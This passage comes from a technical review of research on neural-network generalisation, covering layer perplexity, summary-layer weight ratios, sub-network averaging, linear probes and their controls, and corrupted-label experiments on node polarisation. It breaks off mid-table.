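where the sum runs over the patterns that occur. If 1,000 images all have different patterns, the perplexity is 1,000, and if they all share one pattern it is 1. Rare patterns have little influence. If 900 images share one pattern and the other 100 each have their own, there are 101 patterns but the perplexity is only about 2.2.

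They measured perplexity on test images, about 1,000 per class. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, it was almost 1,000 in the first two layers and close to 1 in the later ones. The fall was sharp, especially in wide networks, and more gradual on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Once networks reached a certain size, perplexity fell in much the same way regardless of how many layers or nodes they had. Any further layers mostly passed the class patterns along.

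Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their early layers and higher test error. Even 20 nodes allow more than a million patterns, so a shortage of possible patterns cannot explain this. Davel and colleagues suggest that wider networks represent examples in a way that favours generalisation. That is plausible, but width also changes many other things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of perplexity.

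Low perplexity alone does not imply accuracy. A layer that gave every image the same pattern would have a perplexity of 1 for all ten classes without distinguishing them, so one must also check whether different classes share patterns. Mouton and Davel found no pattern shared between training images of different classes at any layer of their MNIST networks with 100 nodes per layer. With 20 nodes per layer, some classes did share patterns. At the fifth layer of one network, four untypical fives had the same pattern as 3,221 threes. The network still classified all its training images correctly, so the sizes of the activations must have distinguished those fives from the threes.

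The fall in perplexity may not extend to other architectures. *Studying the Evolution of Neural Activation Patterns During Training* (Hartmann, Franzen and Brodehl, 2021) tracked the entropy of on/off patterns in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the final layers had low entropy in networks without skip connections but higher entropy in residual networks. This measure differs from layer perplexity because it pools all the classes, but the result is still a reason not to treat class-specific patterns in the last layers as a general sign of a well-trained network.

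### Are the nodes independent?

Multiplying the nodes' probabilities is justified only if the nodes are independent within each class, and Davel and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore possible dependence. Suppose the node from the slides has an exact copy. The copy adds no evidence, yet it raises the odds for class 1 from 8.1 to 66. If another node favours class 3 by 20 to 1, the layer chooses class 3 by about 2.5 to 1 without the copy, but class 1 by 3.3 to 1 with it.

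Domingos and Pazzani proved that the product rule can pick the best class even when dependence makes its probabilities badly wrong. On 28 real datasets, many with clear dependences, it was more accurate than a standard decision-tree method on 19 and less accurate on 9. The high accuracy of Davel and colleagues' layer classifiers is therefore not evidence that the nodes are independent.

Domingos and Pazzani also used a measure of dependence that one could apply to the on/off states of two nodes, A and B:

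D(A, B | C) = H(A|C) + H(B|C) − H(A, B|C).

Here H is the uncertainty that remains once the class C is known. D is zero if the nodes are independent within each class, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty of either node alone. This limit matters in the later layers, where a node may be on for nearly all of a class or almost none of it. Its state then hardly varies within the class, so D must be close to zero. The independence assumption then does little harm for typical examples, though it may still fail for atypical ones, where several nodes could switch together.

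In the first layers, on/off states vary widely within a class and D can be large. The early layers may therefore perform worse partly because of the product rule, and not only because of their representations. In those layers, the continuous classifier performs worse as width increases, which would fit this explanation because adding overlapping nodes makes the rule count the same evidence more often. This is only suggestive, since each width uses a separately trained network.

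Experiments on artificial data suggest one way such dependence could arise. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) generated examples from 30 hidden patterns, grouped them into two classes, and trained networks with one layer of 1,000 nodes. Individual nodes came to respond strongly to some patterns within a class and weakly to others, sometimes separating these patterns more than they separated the two classes. Two nodes that favour the same pattern will tend to switch on together, so they are dependent even within the class. This dependence can't be seen from the share of a class that activates a node, because 30% could be a scattering of examples or the whole of one subgroup.

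This specialisation was also related to generalisation. With moderate noise in the training inputs, the nodes separated the patterns and the network generalised well. With heavy noise, the network memorised its examples and its most influential node responded to the patterns quite differently. Without the ReLU, with only one hidden node, or with too little noise, specialisation did not appear and accuracy was only about 80%. The setting is much simpler than image classification, but the results support the idea that subgroups within a class matter.

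In wide networks, nodes can depend on each other extremely strongly. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept a random selection of nodes in the last hidden layer and removed the rest, without retraining. About 50 of 512 nodes were enough to keep training accuracy near 100% on a task of telling odd digits from even ones, and about 100 of 512 were enough on CIFAR-10. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly from such a selection.

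This much redundancy means that the nodes are not independent overall, but the product rule requires independence only within each class. The formula partly reconstructs the difference between classes, which the rule allows for. The redundancy appeared only in networks that had reached zero training error with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so it may not hold for the networks that Davel and colleagues stopped training early. A direct test would measure dependence between nodes in those networks separately for each class.

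### The summary-layer study

Davel instead looked for signs of generalisation in the weights. The networks had one large hidden layer followed by a "summary layer" of only two nodes, A and B, which fed the ten outputs. Each network therefore had to classify a digit using only the values of these two nodes.

Let a_A and a_B be the activations of the summary nodes, and let w_{sA} be the weight from node A to the output for class s. The output for class s is higher than the output for class t when

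a_A w_{sA} + a_B w_{sB} > a_A w_{tA} + a_B w_{tB}.

If w_{sA} is larger than w_{tA} and a_B is positive, one can rearrange this as

a_A / a_B > (w_{tB} − w_{sB}) / (w_{sA} − w_{tA}).

The left side is the activation ratio, which depends on the example, and the right side is the weight ratio, which is fixed once training ends. For instance, if class s has weights of 2 and 1 from A and B, and class t has weights of 1 and 3, the weight ratio is 2. An example with activations of 5 and 2 has an activation ratio of 2.5, and the outputs are 12 for s and 11 for t. With activations of 3 and 2, the activation ratio is 1.5, and the outputs are 8 for s and 9 for t.

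With ten classes, the weight ratios divide the possible activation ratios into ranges, one for each class. If a_B is zero, the ratio is undefined, and one digit in Davel's main example relied on this case. Every pair of digits whose confusion accounted for more than 0.2 percentage points of the error, such as 3 and 8, had neighbouring ranges.

Each node in the large hidden layer also has a node ratio, its weight to A divided by its weight to B. In a 300-node network that generalised well, relatively few hidden nodes were active for each class, and their node ratios tended to lie near that class's range. This could make the classification robust. For example, if three nodes contribute 4, 6 and 1 to A and 2, 3 and 0.5 to B, any combination of them produces a ratio of 2, so a new digit that activates only some of the usual nodes still falls in the right range.

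Davel compared this network with another of the same size, trained with a random starting point and learning rate chosen to give poor generalisation.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 300-node network | 0.984 | 0.950 | 3.4 |
| Poor 300-node network | 0.989 | 0.887 | 10.2 |

In the poor network, the weight ratios were bunched together and the sample sets were much less ordered. The node ratios and weight ratios come from the weights alone, so Davel argues that one could tell which network would generalise better before testing either. Training accuracy could not have shown this, because a network with 600 hidden nodes had the same training accuracy as the poor one, 0.989, but a test accuracy of 0.950.

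The comparison is promising but is weak evidence for a general rule. Davel describes the two networks as extreme examples, and chose the second because it generalised badly. Networks in between reportedly showed intermediate behaviour, but Davel reports no measured relationship and does not settle which indicator best captures the difference. The learning rate might have changed both the ratios and the test accuracy without one causing the other. The two-node layer is also a severe restriction. Mouton and Davel's ordinary MNIST networks, with 100 nodes per layer, reached about 98% accuracy on test images. It is unknown whether the same ratios matter in a network without this bottleneck.

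### Sub-networks as classifiers

Groups of nodes are an intermediate level between single nodes and whole layers. Dropout is a natural way to define such groups, because each training step updates only the sub-network of nodes left switched on. In *Do Neural Networks Generalize from Self-Averaging Sub-classifiers*, Sun and Chatain (2022) compare these sub-networks to the members of a boosted classifier. Boosting trains a series of simple classifiers, each giving more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes. One explanation for why boosting resists overfitting is self-averaging, in which many classifiers fit the training data but respond differently to noise, so their individual errors largely cancel.

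Sun and Chatain's paper is a research proposal, although its abstract describes experimental evidence and theoretical analysis. They prove neither of the two statements they label theorems. The first states that a network passes through phases matching successive rounds of boosting, and the second that training makes the outputs of nodes and sub-networks less correlated. They offer ideas for proving both under added assumptions, and they introduce one consequence of the second with the words "if true". A separate conjecture relates the complexity of a network to that of a matching boosted classifier. They have planned experiments but not run them, and the only plots come from earlier work by other researchers.

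Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018), in *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, did measure sub-networks, though without dropout in their main example. They split the last layer's contribution to the output into K parts,

z = Σ_m w_m g_m = Σ_k f_k,  f_k = Σ_m α_{m,k} g_m,

where g_m is the activation of node m, w_m is its output weight, and the new weights α_{m,k} add up to w_m over all the parts. They required each part to use at most half of the nodes and to classify every training example correctly, then searched for weights that met these conditions.

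In a ten-layer network trained on 400 points with noisy labels, the search found eight sub-networks. The noise meant that even the best possible rule would get about 10% of new points wrong. Each sub-network had 100% training accuracy and between 79% and 82% test accuracy, compared with 85% for the full network. Adding their outputs together reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from between 18 and 21 points to 15. The sub-networks' errors had an average correlation of 0.6, so they overlapped but were not identical.

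This shows that the network's output can be written as a sum of less accurate classifiers, but not that the network generalises because of such a sum. The search accepted any weights that satisfied the conditions, so the classifiers may be less accurate than the network only because nobody trained them to do well on their own. They also share all the earlier layers.

Doimo and colleagues' random selections avoid the first problem because they keep the original weights. Above a minimum size, the selection's test error approached that of a large ensemble of networks, and the remaining difference shrank roughly as 1/√w for w nodes. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate, so this is good evidence for averaging in the last layer of wide, regularised networks. The pattern disappeared in networks trained without weight decay.

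The link with boosting is weaker. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, compared ordinary dropout with a variant that used the same random switching but, like boosting, updated each sub-network to improve the ensemble's joint prediction. Across 50 matched settings on MNIST, ordinary dropout consistently beat training without dropout, while the boosting-like variant showed no significant advantage (p > 0.7). This result counts against boosting as an explanation of dropout's benefit, but it does not test Sun and Chatain's proposal that ordinary training passes through boosting-like phases.

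Averaging may not fully explain why dropout works either. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained 360 separate networks, each with its own fixed selection of active nodes, and averaged their predictions. The ensemble misclassified 1.66% of MNIST test images, compared with 1.06% for a single dropout network. Training settings chosen to suit dropout may account for part of the difference, but the result suggests that sharing weights between sub-networks helps generalisation in a way that averaging separately trained ones does not.

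## Classifiers fitted to whole layers, and how far to trust their scores

Davel and colleagues' product rule weights every node in a layer equally, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once. A linear probe avoids this by learning a separate weight for each node and class. But the probe can overfit too, and its scores then depend on the probe as well as the layer.

### Linear and nearest-neighbour probes

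Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear probe its usual form for image networks. One runs labelled examples through the trained network, records the representation h_k of each example at layer k, and fits

f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b).

W has one row of weights per class and b has one number per class. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting adjusts only W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). This loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck in a local minimum. A low score therefore doesn't come from an unlucky starting point, although it can with a probe that has hidden layers.

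Alain and Bengio applied such probes to ResNet-50, a network with 16 residual blocks trained on ImageNet. The probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, with only one tiny rise in between. They had averaged or otherwise pooled each channel (the grid of activations that one filter produces) into a single number, so the probes had 256 features to use in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. These extra features can't fully explain the drop in error, because error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 features.

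This early result showed that classes become easier to separate with depth, even though the training loss directly rewards separation only at the output. It covers error on held-out images but not the generalisation gap, because Alain and Bengio did not report the probes' training errors for this network.

A nearest-neighbour probe stores the representations of the training examples with their labels, finds the k stored examples closest to a new one, and predicts their most common label. It has no weights to fit. *DNN or k-NN* (2018) used nearest-neighbour probes and two kinds of linear probe at every layer of a residual network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. With true labels, test accuracy improved gradually from the earlier layers to the later ones.

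With k = 1, each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the probe's training accuracy is 100% at every layer of any network. Training accuracy is informative only if one leaves each example out while classifying it. The probe's scores also depend on how the nodes are scaled, because scaling changes the distances between examples.

### Measuring class separation without a classifier

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, measured how far apart the classes are at each layer without fitting a classifier at all. For two classes with n and m examples, their method joins all the points into a minimal spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. It then counts the links S that join points of different classes and computes the Henze–Penrose statistic

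H = 1 − S(n + m) / (2nm).

With 1,000 examples per class, H is 1 − S/1,000. H is close to 0 when the classes are thoroughly mixed, because about half of the 1,999 links then join different classes. If the two classes form separate clusters joined by a single link, H is 0.999. Waagen and colleagues averaged H over all 45 pairs of the ten classes.

They trained a small network with four convolutional layers and two dense (fully connected) layers five times for each dataset, and calculated how much each layer added to the average H. The table gives the range of the last dense layer's contribution across five networks.

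| Data | Added separation, training | Added separation, validation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 0.750 to 0.758 | −0.016 to 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 0.148 to 0.292 | 0.058 to 0.118 |
| MNIST, true labels | 0.004 to 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.003 |

With random labels, the training classes stayed mixed through all the convolutional layers and separated only in the dense layers, while the validation classes stayed mixed throughout. With true labels, the last layer improved class separation in both sets, but by about twice as much in the training set. MNIST had little room for improvement because nearly all its digit pairs already scored above 0.9 as raw pixels.

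Waagen and colleagues ran permutation tests on these differences, recalculating them after shuffling the values between groups. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the last layer's advantage on training data was far larger than shuffling produced. The p-values are only approximate, though, because each class appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Waagen and colleagues mention that a difference between the two sets of images could contribute to the results with true labels, but this seems unlikely because they split one collection at random.

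The method's main advantage is that it fits nothing and treats both sets identically, so a difference between them can't come from an overfitted probe. The evidence supports the claim that memorised classes first become separate *by distance* in the dense layers. Waagen and colleagues make the stronger claim that the statistic identifies the layers responsible for memorisation, but earlier layers may already contain features specific to particular images that have little effect on distance. Maini and colleagues found that resetting the final layers barely affected memorisation, which is a reason to distinguish the two claims.

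H also says less about the available information than the theory behind it suggests. As the sample grows, H approaches a quantity D, the Henze–Penrose divergence. Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero (2018), in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error*, give the resulting limits on the lowest error any classifier could reach. For two equally common classes they are

½(1 − √D) ≤ lowest error ≤ ½(1 − D).

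Waagen and colleagues measured H = 0.06 for cats and dogs as raw pixels. If D were 0.06, no classifier could get below 38% error on this pair. Yet networks now routinely reach 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a network that accurate can be wrong on at most a quarter of the cats and dogs. The estimate is far too low, presumably because 1,000 images per class are very few in a space of 3,072 pixel values. The true D can't increase from one layer to the next, for the same reason that information can't, so a rise in H through the network means that distances have become more useful at this sample size.

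### The network's fit and the probe's fit

When we fit a probe on the network's own training set, the gap between the probe's training and test scores has two possible sources. The network may separate the classes better in its training examples than in new ones, and the probe may overfit the activations.

A probe can itself cause much of the gap between training and test accuracy. Belcher (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Generalisation in Deep Learning*, took VGG networks trained on ImageNet, kept their weights fixed, and fitted linear probes to classify CIFAR-10. The probes' training accuracy quickly approached 100% with depth, while their test accuracy rose much more slowly. The networks had not trained on the CIFAR-10 images and so could not have memorised them, which means the gap must have come from the probes.

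Two probes trained with identical settings can separate these sources. One learns from the network's training set and the other from a fresh labelled set of the same size, and both are tested on a third set. Scoring the fresh-data probe on the network's training set also helps, because the network was trained on those examples but the probe was not. The table gives invented accuracies (%) for three layers.

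| Layer | Training-set probe: on training set / third set | Fresh-data probe: on fresh set / training set / third set |
|---|---|---|
| X | 99 / 80 | 99 / 80 / 80 |
| Y | 99 / 80 | 82 / 97 / 80 |
| Z | 99 / 70 | 87 / 90 / 85 |

A conventional study would report only the middle column, where X and Y look the same. In layer X, the fresh-data probe has the same 19-point gap even though the network was trained on none of the images involved. The probe also does equally well on the training set and the third set. The layer therefore represents new images the same way as those the network was trained on, and the gap comes from the probe.

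In layer Y, the fresh-data probe hardly overfits, with a gap of 2 points, but it scores 17 points higher on the network's training images than on the third set. So at this layer, the network separates its training images better than new ones.

In layer Z, the fresh-data probe scores 15 points higher than the training-set probe on the third set. The layer contains information about new images, but a probe fitted to the training images is worse at extracting it. This could happen if the layer has features that identify memorised images, because the training-set probe would rely on them and new images lack them.

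If both probes do badly on the third set, the result is as ambiguous as any other low probe score. The two parts of the gap also may not add up to the whole. In layer Z, for example, the fresh-data probe's gap is 2 points and its advantage on the training set is 5 points, but the training-set probe's gap is 29 points.

The main drawback is the need for fresh labelled data. For CIFAR-10, one could divide the 10,000 test images into a fresh set and a third set of 5,000 each, and fit the training-set probe on 5,000 of the network's training images. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on the third set would be about 0.6 percentage points, small enough to detect differences like those in the table.

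Another version needs no fresh set. It fits a probe on half of the network's training set, then compares the probe's accuracy on the other half with its accuracy on test images. Neither group is used to fit the probe, so a difference in accuracy reflects the network's fit to its training set. A nearest-neighbour probe that leaves out each example when classifying it achieves the same thing. But this version can miss the problem in layer Z because it has no fresh-data probe for comparison.

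### How many labels a linear probe can fit by chance

A theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965 explains why a probe's training accuracy can be uninformative. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments), and give each one of two labels. With a boundary that need not pass through the origin, the share of all 2^N labellings that a linear classifier can separate perfectly is

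share = 2^{−(N−1)} Σ_{k=0}^{d} C(N−1, k),

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N−1.

For a layer of 512 nodes, the results are:

| Examples | Share of labellings a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| up to 513 | all |
| 900 | more than 99.99% |
| 1,026 | half |
| 1,200 | about 1 in 4 million |

A linear probe can fit almost any labels when there are fewer than about two examples per feature, and almost none perfectly when there are many more. A probe on 512 features therefore can't perfectly fit random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. But a convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 features, more than the number of images, so a linear probe there could reach 100% training accuracy on any labels, even if the network had learned nothing.

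The problem is common in studies of language models, where layers are wide and sets of labelled examples are often small. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, used 1,128 questions, sorted into six levels of cognitive demand, to probe models with 2,560 or 4,096 features per layer. An unrestricted probe could have fitted any assignment of levels to questions. They used six-fold cross-validation, which scores each question with a probe fitted without it, to avoid relying on training accuracy. Accuracy passed 90% at a layer between 2 and 11, depending on the model, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

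Cover's theorem assumes general position, which real representations often violate. If a late layer maps all images of a class to nearly the same point, it is hard to fit a probe that gives two of them different labels. The number of features therefore gives only an upper limit on the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and its actual capacity has to be measured.

### Controls

We can measure this freedom directly by shuffling the training labels and fitting the probe again. *Training* accuracy on the shuffled labels shows how much the probe can memorise at that layer. If it is 100%, we learn nothing from 100% training accuracy on the true labels. Test accuracy should fall to chance after shuffling, as it did in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), where probes for 1,000 classes scored between 0.02% and 0.20% (chance is 0.1%).

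That second result is a useful check for mistakes, such as test examples leaking into the training set, but a correctly run experiment would nearly always pass it. It doesn't rule out a large gap, because the probe may have memorised the random labels of its training examples, which wouldn't help it on the test set.

Any control should be run at every layer. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) repeats the shuffled-label test for all 49 representations it compares, with the same examples, folds and starting weights. It also keeps each speaker's recordings in a single fold, so that a probe can't do well on new recordings by recognising the speaker.

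Even an untrained layer can make classes easier to separate. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to the layers of an untrained convolutional network and found that test error on MNIST fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer, mostly because of the first ReLU. A probe accuracy of 98% on MNIST is therefore not evidence that training improved a layer.

The size of this effect depends on the architecture. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) probed networks that classify particle tracks from physics detectors. Probes on untrained networks did much better than a naive classifier, and training added more for a ResNet than for PointNet, a network designed for sets of points. Untrained networks are also useful in gap studies because they have fitted no examples, so any gap there comes from the probe. That gap is only a rough baseline for the trained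 network, whose representations have a different shape and may be easier or harder to overfit.

**Control tasks.** Test accuracy can include memorisation if the same items recur in the training and test sets, as words do in text. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them for each word, and it can then apply them to the same words in the test set. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

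A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 nodes scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not consistently help. Reducing the hidden layer to ten nodes raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points.

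Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers:

| Representation (linear probe) | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, which barely beat probes on an untrained layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that first-layer probes score well partly because word identity is easy to read from that layer. It is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there must rely more on information the network has computed from context.

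*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can explain success on a control task. Its own probe, which prompted a language model for the answers, scored 74.48% on a similar control. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although another comparison there suggested the opposite. The objection is sound, because a representation that preserves word identity makes the control task easier for any probe. Selectivity therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, and it works better for comparing different probes on one layer, or one probe across layers, than as an absolute score.

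In ordinary image classification, most pictures occur only once, so giving each picture a random label amounts to shuffling the labels. A control task becomes useful when the dataset contains several pictures of the same object or near-copies of the same scene.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the standard baseline for probe accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a language model trained on benchmark questions. Because it compares two sets of questions, it also requires checking how well the best classifier could tell them apart using surface features alone. The same check makes sense for a generalisation gap. If training and test examples differ in some obvious way, part of the gap comes from that difference.

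Layers with more features give a probe more freedom, so comparisons between layers are fairer when every probe gets the same number of features. For Inception v3, a large image network, Alain and Bengio gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features. They acknowledge that this is not quite fair, because some layers had about 4,000 features to choose from and one had 426,320. Random projection mixes all the features into a smaller number, so no single feature is discarded entirely. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a projection to 64 features among its controls, to test how much information survives the compression.

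Any such reduction can lower the scores of layers that spread their information across many dimensions. It is safer to repeat the comparison at several sizes and trust an ordering of layers only if it holds at all of them. Many language models have the same width at every layer, which removes the most obvious imbalance, though representations may still vary in fewer directions at some layers than at others.

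### Readable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that the network doesn't use. For some questions this doesn't matter. Ketha and Ramaswamy's probe far outscored the network itself, and their finding was that the network left this information unused. It matters more when someone uses a probe's generalisation gap to explain the network's, because the two may make different mistakes. One simple check is whether they misclassify the same test examples. Prediction depth relies on a similar comparison.

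The usual reply is to remove what the probe found and see whether the network suffers. If ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, one replaces each representation h by

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

and runs the rest of the network. A large drop in accuracy supposedly means that the network used the information, and no drop means that it didn't.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a layer stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a newly fitted probe can read the second copy perfectly. The label is still available, but the network's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. Jiang found this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After Jiang removed one direction, new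 probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

A stronger test removes one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe beats chance. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced the method of erasing information this way and then checking the model's behaviour. Jiang added a comparison with random subspaces of the same size, because deleting many directions can harm performance whatever they contain. On the odd-or-even task and a task that involved reordering three items, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model. In several of those nine, some readable information remained when the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions. Removing random subspaces reduced accuracy above chance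 by at most 3.9%.

So the information that had seemed unused was mostly essential. The one clear exception was a run in which the model still solved the task after the erasure brought a new probe down to chance. This shows that a model can do without information that a probe can read, at least in the linear form that the probe reads. Results varied widely between runs, and the method can't rule out information stored in a nonlinear form.

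More importantly for locating errors, in every pretrained model that Jiang tested on tracking bracket nesting depth, the layer with the best probe came after the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, the probe peaked at 98.8% in the last layer, but the largest drop, about 30 points, came from removing the direction at layer 7, counting from zero. Removing a direction measures how sensitive the model is to that direction, not whether the model needs the information, so the computation doesn't necessarily happen in layer 7. In the small models, there was often no single best probe layer because two to four consecutive layers tied at 100%. Jiang found that the choice among them could determine whether removing a direction appeared to matter at all.

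## Corrupted-data experiments on nodes

A node that is active for only one or two training examples may have memorised them, but ordinary data includes no record of which examples a network had to memorise. Deliberately corrupting some examples provides that record. In *Benign interpolation of noise in deep learning* (2020), Theunissen, Davel and Barnard corrupted a known share of the training examples and recorded which ones activated each node. The article extends their 2019 conference paper, *Insights regarding overfitting on noise in deep learning*.

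The experiments used fully connected ReLU networks with ten hidden layers of 512 nodes, each trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes. Training used no dropout, weight decay or early stopping. Three datasets, three kinds of corruption, eleven levels of corruption from 0 to 100%, and three random starting points gave 297 networks. Of these, 293 fitted all 55,000 training examples, and the other four missed at most two.

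### Wrong labels and wrong pictures

The three kinds of corruption were:

- **Labels.** The picture stays the same, but its label changes to one of the other nine classes at random. Every corrupted label is therefore wrong, whereas a draw from all ten classes would leave a tenth of them right by chance.
- **Gaussian inputs.** The label stays the same, but random noise replaces every pixel. The noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the original picture's pixels.
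- **Structured inputs.** The label stays the same, but the picture turns 90 degrees anticlockwise and its light and dark values swap.

On clean test images, error rose roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels. The two kinds of input corruption had almost no effect on error until very little true data was left.

The likely reason is that a mislabelled 3 still looks like a 3, so whatever the network learns from it also affects its answers for genuine 3s. No test image looks like Gaussian noise, and none looks much like a dark digit lying on its side against a light background. Corrupting inputs does harm mainly by reducing the number of clean examples, and about 5,500 of them remain even at 90% corruption.

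Theunissen and colleagues considered two explanations. The network might memorise individual examples and classify a test image according to the training images it resembles. Or it might have separate regions, some with general rules and others with special cases for the corrupted examples. They acknowledged that the test errors fit both explanations.

The test errors can't be evidence that some nodes specialise in noise, because they would also arise in a method without nodes. A nearest-neighbour rule that normally gets 3% of test images wrong would get about 22% wrong if 20% of the training labels were wrong, because the nearest training image would often have a false label. Gaussian images would do little harm because they would almost never be the nearest. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) places the nearest-neighbour rule and fully fitted networks in the same "tempered" category,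 in which label noise does lasting but limited harm.

*The Missing Margin* (Theunissen, Mouton and Davel, 2023) repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and this time replacing 10% of the pictures with Gaussian noise noticeably raised the error. Some of the increase may come from having 10% fewer clean pictures, which could be checked by training a network on the clean pictures alone. The paper also measured each training example's margin, the smallest change to the picture that alters the prediction. Wrong labels shrank the margins of clean examples considerably, while Gaussian inputs had little effect on them, especially in large networks. The noise images were very far from all other images on MNIST, but less far on CIFAR-10. The effect of a corrupted example seems to depend on how close it is to real ones.

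### The cosine measure

To look inside the networks, Theunissen and colleagues first measured how closely the examples in a node's sample set (those that activate it) match the direction of its incoming weights. For node i in layer l and example s, the cosine is

cos θ = a^s_{l,i} / (‖w_{l,i}‖ ‖a^s_{l−1}‖),

where a^s_{l,i} is the node's activation, w_{l,i} its incoming weights and a^s_{l−1} the previous layer's representation. They averaged this over each node's sample set and then over the nodes in the layer, leaving out nodes that no example activated. For example, a node with weights (3, 4) and an input of (4, 3) has an activation of 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For an input of (5, 0) it is 0.6. If these are the only two examples in the sample set, the node's average is 0.78.

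Cosines were generally lower in early layers than in later ones. Compared with clean data, the network reached high values in later layers with wrong labels and in earlier layers with Gaussian inputs. Structured inputs changed the pattern only slightly. On Fashion-MNIST, whose classes overlap more, high values appeared in even later layers.

These results suggest the network needs more layers to sort examples when similar pictures have conflicting labels. But the measure is sensitive to rescaling. In the example above, dividing the first input by 10 and multiplying its weight by 10 leaves the node's activation at 24, but the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.26. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different cosines, which makes comparisons between separately trained networks less reliable.

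### Polarisation

The second measure concerns the mix of examples in a sample set. For class c and node i,

polarisation(c, i) = 2 |½ − corrupted share|,

where the corrupted share is the proportion of corrupted examples among those of class c that activate the node. If 72 of 80 such examples are corrupted, the share is 0.9 and the polarisation is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if only 8 were corrupted, because the measure ignores which kind the node favours. A layer's polarisation is the average over all its nodes and classes.

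Theunissen and colleagues found that sample sets tended to consist mostly of either clean or corrupted examples. This polarisation was clearest with Gaussian inputs. With wrong labels, it was lower in the early layers, and with structured inputs, it changed little with depth.

They took this as support for the idea that the network is compartmentalised, with some nodes fitting the true data and others fitting the noise. In their account, the nodes that fit corrupted inputs stay off for clean test images, so the network can fit this noise without harming its predictions. Wrong labels do more damage because the mislabelled pictures look normal, so test images also activate the nodes that fit the mislabelled pictures. Extra nodes help by giving the network more room to keep signal and noise apart. Theunissen later called this the modular fitting hypothesis.

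### The missing baseline

A node can have high polarisation without distinguishing corrupted examples from clean ones, which weakens the evidence. If 20% of a class is corrupted and a node responds to corrupted and clean examples alike, about 20% of its sample set will also be corrupted, so its polarisation will be about 2 × |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6. At noise rate p, such a node has a polarisation of about |1 − 2p|, provided its sample set is large.

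Small sample sets raise the score further. A set with only one example of a class always scores 1. The table gives the average polarisation of a node that is unaffected by corruption, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Examples of the class in the sample set | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted | 50% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
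| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

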